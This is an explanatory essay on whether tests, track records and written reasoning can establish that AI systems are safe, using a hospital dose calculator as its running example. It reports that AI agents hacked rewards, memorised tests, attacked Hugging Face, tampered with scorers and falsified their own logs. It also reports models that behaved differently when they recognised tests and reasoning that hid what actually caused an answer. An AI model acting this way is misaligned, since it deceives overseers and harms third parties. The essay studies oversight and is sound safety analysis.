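The hospital's 20,000 old prescriptions are good evidence about its new dose calculator if the AI system wrote the program without seeing them, but much weaker evidence if the system could repeatedly run the comparison and change the code until every dose matched. In the second case, the program may calculate doses properly, or it may contain a table of the 20,000 cases and give meaningless doses for any other patient.

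*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a real program of this kind. An AI agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines of code that memorised the test inputs. Those tests couldn't reveal the problem, though anyone who read the code could have seen it.

### How training rewards cheating

Passing tests is only a proxy for working software. An AI system tries many ways to pass the tests, and training makes the successful ones more common. An attempt that exploits a flaw in a test gets the same reward as one that works properly, so training can produce reward hacking without any intention to cheat.

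A system may take a while to find the flaw. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played ten games of Wordle in a row, guessing a hidden word in each, and could cheat by finding the solution. Two of them never cheated. The other three often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the solution and used it.

How often training rewards cheating depends on how hard the task is. If h is the share of attempts that pass honestly and c is the share that pass by cheating, then

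P(cheated, given a pass) = c / (c + h)

Suppose 20% of attempts at an easy task pass honestly and 1% pass by cheating. Cheating then earns about 5% of the rewards. On a task so hard that only 0.1% of attempts pass honestly, the same 1% rate of cheating earns 91% of the rewards. If training makes cheating grow faster than honest success, passing the same test is weaker evidence of honest success at the end of training than at the start.

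These figures are invented, but *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) reports a pattern that fits them. Thaman gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek-AI trained on rewards for final answers and format. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions.

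### Agents that attacked a company to study their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The benchmark's developers had included some impossible tasks by mistake.

The evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research investigated what happened next. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

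Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. According to METR, they could have submitted these flags and passed. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, a check that OpenAI hadn't set up. So they spent days trying to make a cheat look legitimate by tampering with the programs they were meant to attack, the scorer and the records of their own actions. They broke into Hugging Face to look for other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that this search was the most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack.

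An obvious remedy for reward hacking is to check how a system got its result as well as the result itself. Here, expecting such a check led agents to work on falsifying the evidence. In about 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that METR examined, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. The investigators noticed only small trials of falsification, and they saw no agent find a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, the end of the period they studied.

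The counts are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". They couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

### Tests that reject good work and accept bad work

Ordinary benchmarks also contain impossible tasks. In SWE-bench Pro, a model must add a feature to real software so that new tests pass and existing features still work. OpenAI recommended it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) because the older benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its problems had appeared in training data. Five months later, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* and estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken.

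For this audit, an automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, and OpenAI had two groups review them. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, or 27% of the benchmark. Experienced software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34%. Neither group looked at the tasks the filter had passed, so both could have missed other broken tasks. A separate audit of the whole benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

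Some of the tests are too strict and reject working programs because they require details that the instructions never mention, such as the exact name the original programmer gave to part of the code. Others are too weak and let an incomplete feature pass. The engineers found weak tests in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the AI-assisted review found them in 4.1%. A developer who trained a model on such tasks would penalize some working programs and reward some incomplete ones.

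The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. They could have passed those with incomplete work, by guessing missing details or by remembering the original code. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

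### How far cheating can change a score

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time. The length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. The result depended heavily on what METR did with such attempts:

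| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting it as failure assumes the model couldn't have done those tasks honestly, but nobody knows whether it could, because it didn't try. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success even under the usual rule.

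Zhao and colleagues measured the problem with two sets of tests. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small program that reads data files to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features and run them as often as they liked. Hidden tests then used the same features in combination. For a database, a visible test might join two tables and another might group results, while a hidden test did both in one query. The written instructions already required the features to work together, so a sound program should have passed both sets. The measure of reward hacking was

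gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. On tasks whose reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines, the largest gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points. On those with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, because a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference solution, though length explained only a fifth of the variation. Letting the agents work longer didn't reliably close the gap, and sometimes widened it.

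These figures probably overstate deliberate cheating. *Countdown-Code* (2026) notes that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't evidence of reward hacking on its own, because an honest program can contain bugs. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect if many of the failures came from lack of skill. But whatever its cause, a gap is still bad news for someone deciding whether to use the program.

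### What maintainers would accept

Maintainers, the people responsible for open-source software, can reject code that passes every test. They decide which proposed changes, known as pull requests, to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared their judgement with automated tests. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

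Maintainers can be inconsistent or overly fussy, so METR also showed them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model with 34% approval scored 50%. Even after this adjustment, the approval rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half the changes that passed.

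They rejected some for poor style and others for breaking other code or failing to solve the problem. Poor style isn't cheating, but a system that learns only from tests isn't rewarded for writing code that the next programmer can read, just as the pharmacy's AI planner wasn't rewarded for leaving time for training.

This study improved on a 2025 comparison in which METR's own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The agents were still at a disadvantage because they couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human programmer would. METR thinks better instructions might fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for current models.

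### When every sensor reads well

The ExploitGym agents tried to change the evidence of success. When a system manipulates several measurements to make the result look good, researchers call it measurement tampering. An overseer who relies on those measurements will see nothing wrong.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) uses an imaginary vault to explain the problem. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond, using plans too complicated for the owner to follow. The system predicts what a camera in the vault will show after each plan, and the owner judges the plan by that picture. If a plan lets a thief take the diamond but makes the camera show it still on its pedestal, the owner will rate that plan as highly as one that stops the thief.

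More cameras would make tampering harder. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool them all. They also think it would be dangerous to need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

Their alternative starts from what the system must have worked out. It couldn't have predicted the false picture without information about the tampering, so people could try to train another part of it, the reporter, to answer questions using that information. But they can check its answers only in cases simple enough for them to know what happened, and two very different reporters would pass:

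| What happens | What the camera shows | A reporter that uses the system's information | A reporter that predicts what people would believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond | "Safe" | "Safe" |
| The thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| The thief takes the diamond and the camera shows a false picture | Diamond | "Gone" | "Safe" |

People can supply training answers for the first two rows but not the third, because they would be fooled too. Training might therefore produce either reporter. If people make mistakes in their answers, training will favour the reporter that predicts their beliefs, because that reporter will reproduce the mistakes.

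The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, then offered prizes for solutions. One strategy in its *ELK prize results* compares two worlds that look the same on camera, one with the diamond and one without. A reporter that predicts people's beliefs would give the same answer in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter could also earn this reward by responding to some other difference between the worlds.

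*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gave researchers a way to measure the problem. In one of its four datasets, each example is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something shiny, something hard and something labelled "Diamond". In some examples, all three checks pass even though the diamond is gone.

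A detector had to distinguish these cases from ones where the diamond was safe. It could learn from easy examples without tampering and from harder, unlabeled ones that might include tampering. Its score was the probability that it rated a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing would give 50%. The paper's techniques beat simple methods on most of the datasets but fell short of the best achievable score.

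Roger and colleagues had to create the tampering themselves. Less than three years later, the ExploitGym agents falsified records without anyone asking them to, so the problem is no longer hypothetical. People noticed those falsifications partly because they were crude, whereas the system in the vault example leaves nothing for people to notice.

### Whether cheating spreads

A model that learns to cheat on one task may also cheat on others. *Countdown-Code* trained models in a setting where they could learn reward hacking, then gave them competition-style programming problems with up to three visible tests each. An AI monitor looked for solutions that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers. All the models cheated more after the training. In the worst case, 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats.

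There is less evidence that cheating leads to other kinds of misconduct. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers compared a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of reward hacking with one that wasn't. Both scored 0% on the main measure of misaligned behaviour. The researchers also tested for deception, and concluded that reward hacking causes some misaligned behaviour. A feature they associate with toxic personas was more active in the model trained on reward hacking, which they tentatively describe as an early warning.

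GPT-4o learned from recorded cheating here, so the result may not hold for a model that discovers cheats for itself during training. The Hugging Face attack was serious misconduct in pursuit of a better score, but METR didn't investigate how training had produced it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to find out whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work.

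### Keeping a check out of the system's reach

People who rely on verified results can answer that all this shows how not to use a test. The hospital could hold back 5,000 of its prescriptions. If a program gets one patient in a thousand wrong, the chance that it matches all 5,000 hidden prescriptions is

0.999^5,000 ≈ 0.7%

Testing on hidden cases protects strongly against a program that has memorised the other 15,000. The protection weakens if the hospital keeps using the same hidden cases to choose among new attempts. If it tests a hundred memorising programs that fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 49%. The protection also depends on the cases staying hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes exploited METR's evaluation to reveal information about the hidden tests.

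If developers never use a test in training, training can't have tailored the system to that test's particular flaws. But a system that has learned to look for flaws may still find them in a test it wasn't trained on. The agents in ExploitGym attacked its scorer even though it was an evaluation rather than a training run.

Independent measurements give the hospital evidence that the AI system can't easily change. For example, a laboratory could measure how much of a drug is in patients' blood, using equipment the AI system can't reach. This would reveal a program that prints the expected dose but gives too much of the drug, even if nobody understood the program. The laboratory shouldn't get its results through software that the same AI system maintains, because the system might then be able to change them.

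Developers can also plant traps. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds deliberate weaknesses to 89 realistic coding tasks and automatically detects when an agent exploits one. Nobody has to judge afterwards whether the agent cheated, so models are much easier to compare. The traps can't measure how often an agent exploits flaws that nobody planted, and an agent that recognises a trap may avoid it and still cheat elsewhere.

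Later audits can find problems that no one thought to test for, as when the maintainers noticed poor code and OpenAI's engineers noticed faulty tests. But audits are slow and expensive. The Hugging Face investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI computing and took place after the attack. The hospital could afford to audit a sample of its dose calculations every month, but that wouldn't help a patient who had already received a dangerous dose.

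### Whether reading the reasoning catches more

Written reasoning has revealed things that a score couldn't. The Hugging Face investigators read the agents' chains of thought and learned that many knew their actions were outside their assigned task, and why they joined the attack anyway. A scorer that checked only the flag would have passed any agent that submitted a flag the agent had generated itself. Thaman found an explicit rationale for the cheating in the reasoning of 72% of the episodes, so an overseer who looked only for such statements would have missed the other 28%. Neither investigation compared how much cheating people catch with and without the reasoning, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

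The ExploitGym agents tried to falsify records of their actions but did little to disguise their reasoning. METR thinks one possible cause is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their chains of thought, so training has put less pressure on them to make that text look innocent. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because more dangerous tendencies would probably have been visible too. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaves much less, because that model may have learned to evade detection.

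## How far a track record can be trusted

A track record such as the hospital's six-month log is stronger evidence the more doses it covers and the more closely future doses resemble them.

### How many successes are enough

Suppose each dose has the same small chance p of being dangerously wrong, independently of the others. The chance of n doses without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record would be an unlikely piece of luck, so statisticians set a 95% upper bound on the failure rate by solving

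(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For large n, the answer is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

If the dose calculator gives the right answer for all 20,000 old prescriptions, the upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 6,700 doses. A hospital that gives 500 doses a day could still give a dangerous one every two weeks. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the hospital would need three million doses without a failure, which would take more than 16 years. If one dose failed, the total needed would rise to about 4.7 million.

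Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask how long a system that has never failed will keep working. For an observer who has no other evidence about it, they derive

P(no failure for a further time t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is how long the system has already run. After six months without a failure, the dose calculator has an 86% chance of lasting another month, a 50% chance of lasting another six months and a 9% chance of lasting another five years.

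The pharmacist has other evidence, such as the proof. In the simplest version of Littlewood and Strigini's general formula, prior confidence works like b extra hours of running without failure, so t₀ + b replaces t₀. If someone tests a system for a thousand hours without failure and wants an even chance that it will run for another million hours without failing, b must be 999,000. Nearly all her confidence must come from what she believed before the test, and Littlewood and Strigini insist that such beliefs need a scientific foundation.

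### Reliability that no test can show

The computers that control airliners are often required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini.

Butler and Finelli (1991) calculate in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* how long engineers would have to test a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. With one copy running continuously, the first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. With 10,000 copies it would still take 114 years, and one failure is not enough to estimate the rate well.

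Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the required testing enough. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

Many uses of AI don't need this much reliability. Littlewood and Strigini note that a moderately dependable surgical robot could make patients safer, because human surgeons fail fairly often. A track record can show that a system is better than people at a task they often fail, but showing this for driving is much harder because people drive a long way between serious crashes.

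### What Waymo's record establishes

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, estimated that self-driving cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to provide clear statistical evidence of their safety. They concluded that test driving wasn't a practical way to get that evidence. Americans had about 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles at the time, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need about 270 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher.

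Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, has now driven about that far, mostly as a taxi service. In September 2026, it published figures for its driverless cars in five American cities through the end of June. The cars had driven 271.3 million miles, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

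Waymo compiled these figures itself, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, has studied an earlier part of the record. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Otherwise the study would have counted it as a crash when a Waymo car scraped its underside on a ramp, which a human driver probably wouldn't have reported.

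| | Waymo's figures | IIHS's study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 |
| Injury crashes, compared with human drivers | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Other comparison | 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death | 68% fewer crashes that people would report |

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have been in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been on the same streets. The size of the difference matters as much as the mileage, because a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers would need many more miles to show it.

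Waymo's record doesn't yet show whether its cars prevent deaths. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The figures also cover only city streets, and the comparison group includes drunk and distracted drivers. Someone choosing between Waymo and a careful, sober driver would need a comparison with such drivers alone, but nobody has reliable figures for how far they travel.

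Results also vary by place. In data to March 2026, Waymo reported 62% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. IIHS found 4% more reportable crashes in Austin, though from a small sample. Crash counts also leave out other kinds of harm. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) quotes the safety researcher Phil Koopman, who says such totals can make unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents seem less important.

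Waymo pools miles from many versions of its software because splitting them would leave too few for each version. Before releasing a new version, it checks that version against separate safety criteria instead of relying on the pooled record. The crash figures then provide evidence about whether that process works. Waymo is therefore not proof that results are enough, because its engineers also have to argue before each release that the car is safe.

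### When the next case differs from the last

The 3/n rule assumes that the system stays the same, that new cases resemble old ones, that failures are independent and that people notice them. AI systems often break all of these assumptions.

Developers update their models frequently. If the hospital's supplier changes the dose calculator every month, each version handles only about 15,000 doses, and a clean month shows no more than a failure rate below one in 5,000. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a faulty repair can make a program worse without limit. They also give a formula for judging a development method that has succeeded every time so far. If someone starts with no idea how often it succeeds, then after n successes in a row

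P(the next attempt succeeds) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

If the hospital judged the supplier's updates this way, then after twelve good ones it would still give the next one a 7% chance of being faulty.

A record also applies only to the mixture of cases in it. If 40 of the 20,000 old prescriptions were for premature babies, the bound for premature babies is about 7%, even though the bound for all patients is 0.015%. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that nobody could test a program in one setting and calculate how reliable it would be in another. This is a bigger problem for a general-purpose model, because people keep finding new uses for it, and years of good summaries are weak evidence about its first attempt to manage a power grid.

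Identical copies can also fail together. Butler and Finelli consider a control system that runs three separately written programs once a second and follows the majority. If each program fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about once in 93 million hours. If the failures aren't independent, the chance of a system failure could be anywhere from zero to about 1% an hour. Engineers can't test whether the failures are independent, because they would need the same impossibly long tests. Programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and copies of one AI model have even more in common.

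Mileage can therefore be a misleading measure of safety. Waymo runs about 4,000 cars, and their 271 million miles provide a lot of evidence about ordinary crashes. They provide much less evidence about the risk that one bad update makes thousands of cars fail on the same morning, because each update is a single trial of that risk and there have been far fewer updates than miles.

People also have to notice the failures. If staff recognise only a fraction v of dangerous doses, and their log shows none in n doses, the bound becomes

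3 / (v × n)

If staff recognise one in ten errors, 20,000 doses with no recognised errors show only that the error rate is below one in 670. Even this calculation depends on an estimate of v, the share of errors staff recognise, which is hard to make when they don't know what they are missing.

Overseers can also record a success as a failure. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim imagines an AI system that detects cancers too small for any doctor to see. The hospital marks these diagnoses as mistakes, so the system's score falls as it improves. Someone could correct the record a year later, when the tumours become visible, but only if they went back to check. If doctors rejected a treatment as wrong, there would be no result to check.

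### Models that recognise tests

Companies that can't wait for a record of real use often build one from tests. This works only if the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in real use. A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) examined whether models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Given a random pair, one from a test and one from real use, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have rated the one from the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better when the task involved acting as an agent.

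Recognising a test matters only if it changes how a model behaves, and sometimes it does. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. The model may have recognised tests more often than that, since it can do so without mentioning it. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some tests.

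In January 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined early versions of Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour in its preliminary tests. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted it could learn much without substantial further experiments.

Suppose a system recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Three million clean tests then count as only 300,000, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the system recognises every test, its clean record provides no bound on how often it fails in real use. Records of ordinary work are much better evidence, because if a system behaves well only when it suspects a test, it will sometimes misbehave in ordinary work. But no tester is watching for the misbehaviour there, so the overseer has to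 notice it.

### Chess engines and Go programs

Chess shows how people can come to trust a system whose decisions they can't follow. In 1970, a grandmaster could judge a program by grading its moves. Manheim points out that this stopped working in the late 1990s, when the moves that grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won. Programs now play one another instead, and the results determine their ratings. In the usual rating system, a program's expected share of the points against an opponent rated D points lower is

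1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

so a lead of 400 points means about 91%. One program can outscore a second that outscores every person, and people can measure its lead without understanding any of its moves. Carter notes that the World Computer Chess Championship held its last contest in October 2024. The organisers saw no research value in making programs stronger when people already couldn't beat them.

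Game results are unusually good evidence because the rules determine who won, programs play huge numbers of games, and opponents try to expose every weakness. Most fields have no comparable test. If two AI systems recommend different cancer treatments, for example, doctors can't compare them by treating the same patient a thousand times. Manheim adds that an exam stops being informative once people and machines both get full marks.

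In Go, however, a program with an excellent record turned out to have a serious weakness. The program, KataGo, plays far better than any person in ordinary games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022, revised in 2023), trained a second program only to beat KataGo. This second program won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it played Go badly and lost to human amateurs.

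In their best-known attack, the attacker lets KataGo form a ring of connected stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save its stones. People could learn the method, and one of the researchers, a strong amateur, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

KataGo's developers began training it on such positions. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested this defence and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and training the program to resist them, and the other used a different type of neural network. Some defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring.

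KataGo's record was accurate for the opponents it had faced. It couldn't show how the program would do against someone searching for its worst positions, because the 3/n rule holds only if nobody chooses cases to cause a failure. This matters a lot for software that guards a power grid, because attackers will look for weaknesses. Fewer people would want to attack the dose calculator, but the hospital would still need to consider whether someone could alter the patient data.

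The attack also shows that people can understand a failure without understanding the whole system. Nobody could explain all of KataGo's play. Once the attacking program had found the weakness, people could still describe and reproduce it, but that wasn't enough to remove it.

### The first opportunity to cause a catastrophe

Some of the worst possible failures can't appear in a track record. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people will have to get the alignment of a dangerously capable AI right on the first critical try, because they may not survive a mistake. Suppose an AI system has managed one ward's drug pumps safely for years and then gets control of every pump in the country. Its record includes no trials in which it could have harmed everyone at once, so n is zero and 3/n gives no bound on the risk of that failure.

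A defender of track records can answer that understanding doesn't provide a failure rate either. An engineer who can explain every part of the pump system may still be mistaken, and she has no reliable figure for how often that happens. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that someone who finds an error in a proof still doesn't know whether the program fails often or almost never.

A record of small jobs isn't by itself evidence about a much larger one. Understanding how the system works can help someone judge whether the two are alike. If an engineer can show that the same few lines of code control each hospital pump and that no pump can affect another, she can learn something about the whole country from years of results on one ward. She can learn much less from those results if the system plans centrally and can send commands to all the pumps. Her judgement may be wrong, but without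 it she wouldn't know which past cases to count.

The hospital could also expand the system's control gradually, from one ward to several and then to a whole building. This would expose ordinary faults while they could still do only limited harm. It wouldn't expose a system that behaves well until it controls enough pumps to do something its overseers couldn't stop. For that, the hospital would need limits that don't depend on the system's good behaviour, such as a maximum dose built into each pump and an off switch the system can't reach. Engineers could test those limits directly and often, without waiting for the system to fail.

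## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

An engineer can read a drug pump's code to find out whether one pump can affect another. If a language model chooses the doses, reading its code won't show why it chose a particular dose, because the choice depends on billions of numbers set in training. An overseer who wants to know why will probably start with the model's chain of thought.

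A model's written reasoning helps a pharmacist check a dose only if it is both faithful, meaning that it shows how the model reached its answer, and legible, meaning that she can follow it. Suppose a model recommends 5 milligrams for a child because a consultant suggested that dose, but it writes a calculation from the child's weight and kidney function that also arrives at 5. This reasoning is legible but unfaithful. The pharmacist could follow every line and would wrongly conclude that the consultant's opinion made no difference. If another model did work from weight and kidney function but wrote in private abbreviations, its reasoning would be faithful but not legible.

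### Testing with hints

Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they set up cases where they know one cause of the answer. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question many times, with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model picks D much more often with the hint, the hint must have caused some of those answers. The researchers then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests like this in 2025, and other researchers have since reused their design.

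Scoring the test is harder than it looks, as Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, show with an example. A model that has no idea of the answer picks D 25% of the time without the hint. With the hint, it follows the professor 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks D with a probability of

0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85

The researchers see only the 25% and the 85%, from which they can infer that the hint caused at least 71% (0.60/0.85) of the D answers. The true share is 94% (0.80/0.85). For any single D answer, they can't tell whether the model concealed the hint's influence or would have picked D anyway. Guan and colleagues therefore give full marks for detection to a reader who attributes at least 71% of the D answers to the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) warns that a higher score on this measure doesn't necessarily mean better detection of the answers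 that the hint caused.

*Lie to Me* (2026) reports results for several kinds of hint and two ways of scoring the reasoning:

| Kind of hint | Cases | Faithful, according to a Claude Sonnet judge | Faithful, according to an automatic text search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (social pressure) | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy (social pressure) | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
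| Grader (rule-breaking) | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unethical (rule-breaking) | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By the judge's count, models were more open about hints that involved breaking a rule than about hints that put social pressure on them. The scoring method matters as much as the type of hint. One method rates reasoning about sycophantic hints as faithful almost all the time, and the other rates it as faithful little more than half the time. This may be because a model can mention the professor's opinion without saying that the opinion determined its answer. A faithfulness percentage therefore means little unless the reader knows the scoring method.

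### Tasks too hard to do without writing

A model that is given a professor's answer can adopt it without any working, so its written reasoning need not mention it. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard to do without it. Their group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

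The argument depends on the design of the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. To produce each piece of text, a transformer passes information up through a fixed stack of layers. It can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing text and reading it again. A long enough chain of steps that each depend on the one before can't fit into a single pass, so the model has to use its chain of thought as working memory. People can usually read what it writes there because it learned from human writing.

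Korbak and colleagues distinguish this need to think out loud from a mere tendency to do so. A model may write down its reasons for an easy choice out of habit, but a change in training could remove the habit. The need is harder to remove, but it guarantees only that some of the relevant reasoning appears in the text. Some dangerous actions also don't require much thought.

Later tests mostly support the distinction. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites work by Emmons and colleagues, who found that models had to reveal their reasoning when tasks were hard enough. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites the MonitorBench benchmark, in which a planted answer that mainly affected the final response was harder to detect than a planted condition that shaped the intermediate steps. Guan and colleagues found that their monitors were less reliable when a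 model only had to falsely claim it had finished a task, which takes no complicated reasoning.

This helps someone who wants to follow a difficult derivation, but it helps less with finding side effects. The model might write pages of reasoning about the mathematics of the hospital's new dose calculator, while its decision to store intermediate results in the patient's notes field could require no reasoning and so never appear in those pages.

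### What a reader can detect

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, consider full faithfulness too strict a requirement. A model doing a long multiplication may not bother to write that 2 × 2 = 4. Its account is then incomplete, but anyone who knows the fact can still follow it. They prefer to measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor, usually another AI system, can predict a particular property of a model's behaviour from what it can observe. The result depends on the monitor as well as the model, since reasoning in French is no use to a monitor that doesn't know French. Their score is

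(share of cases with the property that the monitor flags) × (share of cases without it that the monitor clears)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and clears 90% of honest runs scores 0.72. Tossing a coin scores 0.25.

Besides hints, Guan and colleagues used problems with only a few known solutions. One asks how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, was travelling if it covered 1,000 metres before decaying. Physicists listed three ways to reach the answer, each using particular results in relativity. If the model answers correctly, the monitor has to find one of them in the model's reasoning. Other tests used impossible programming tasks, so any model that passed must have cheated.

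OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) reports results from 13 such evaluations. Most leading models were fairly monitorable, and longer reasoning generally made them more so. A monitor that read the chain of thought did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Nobody made that comparison when investigating the ExploitGym agents, so these results are better evidence that reading the reasoning catches more.

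Monitorability was very low, however, on a task that tested whether models agreed with users about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. On the tests without tools, OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-5 were the most monitorable for the length of their reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the least.

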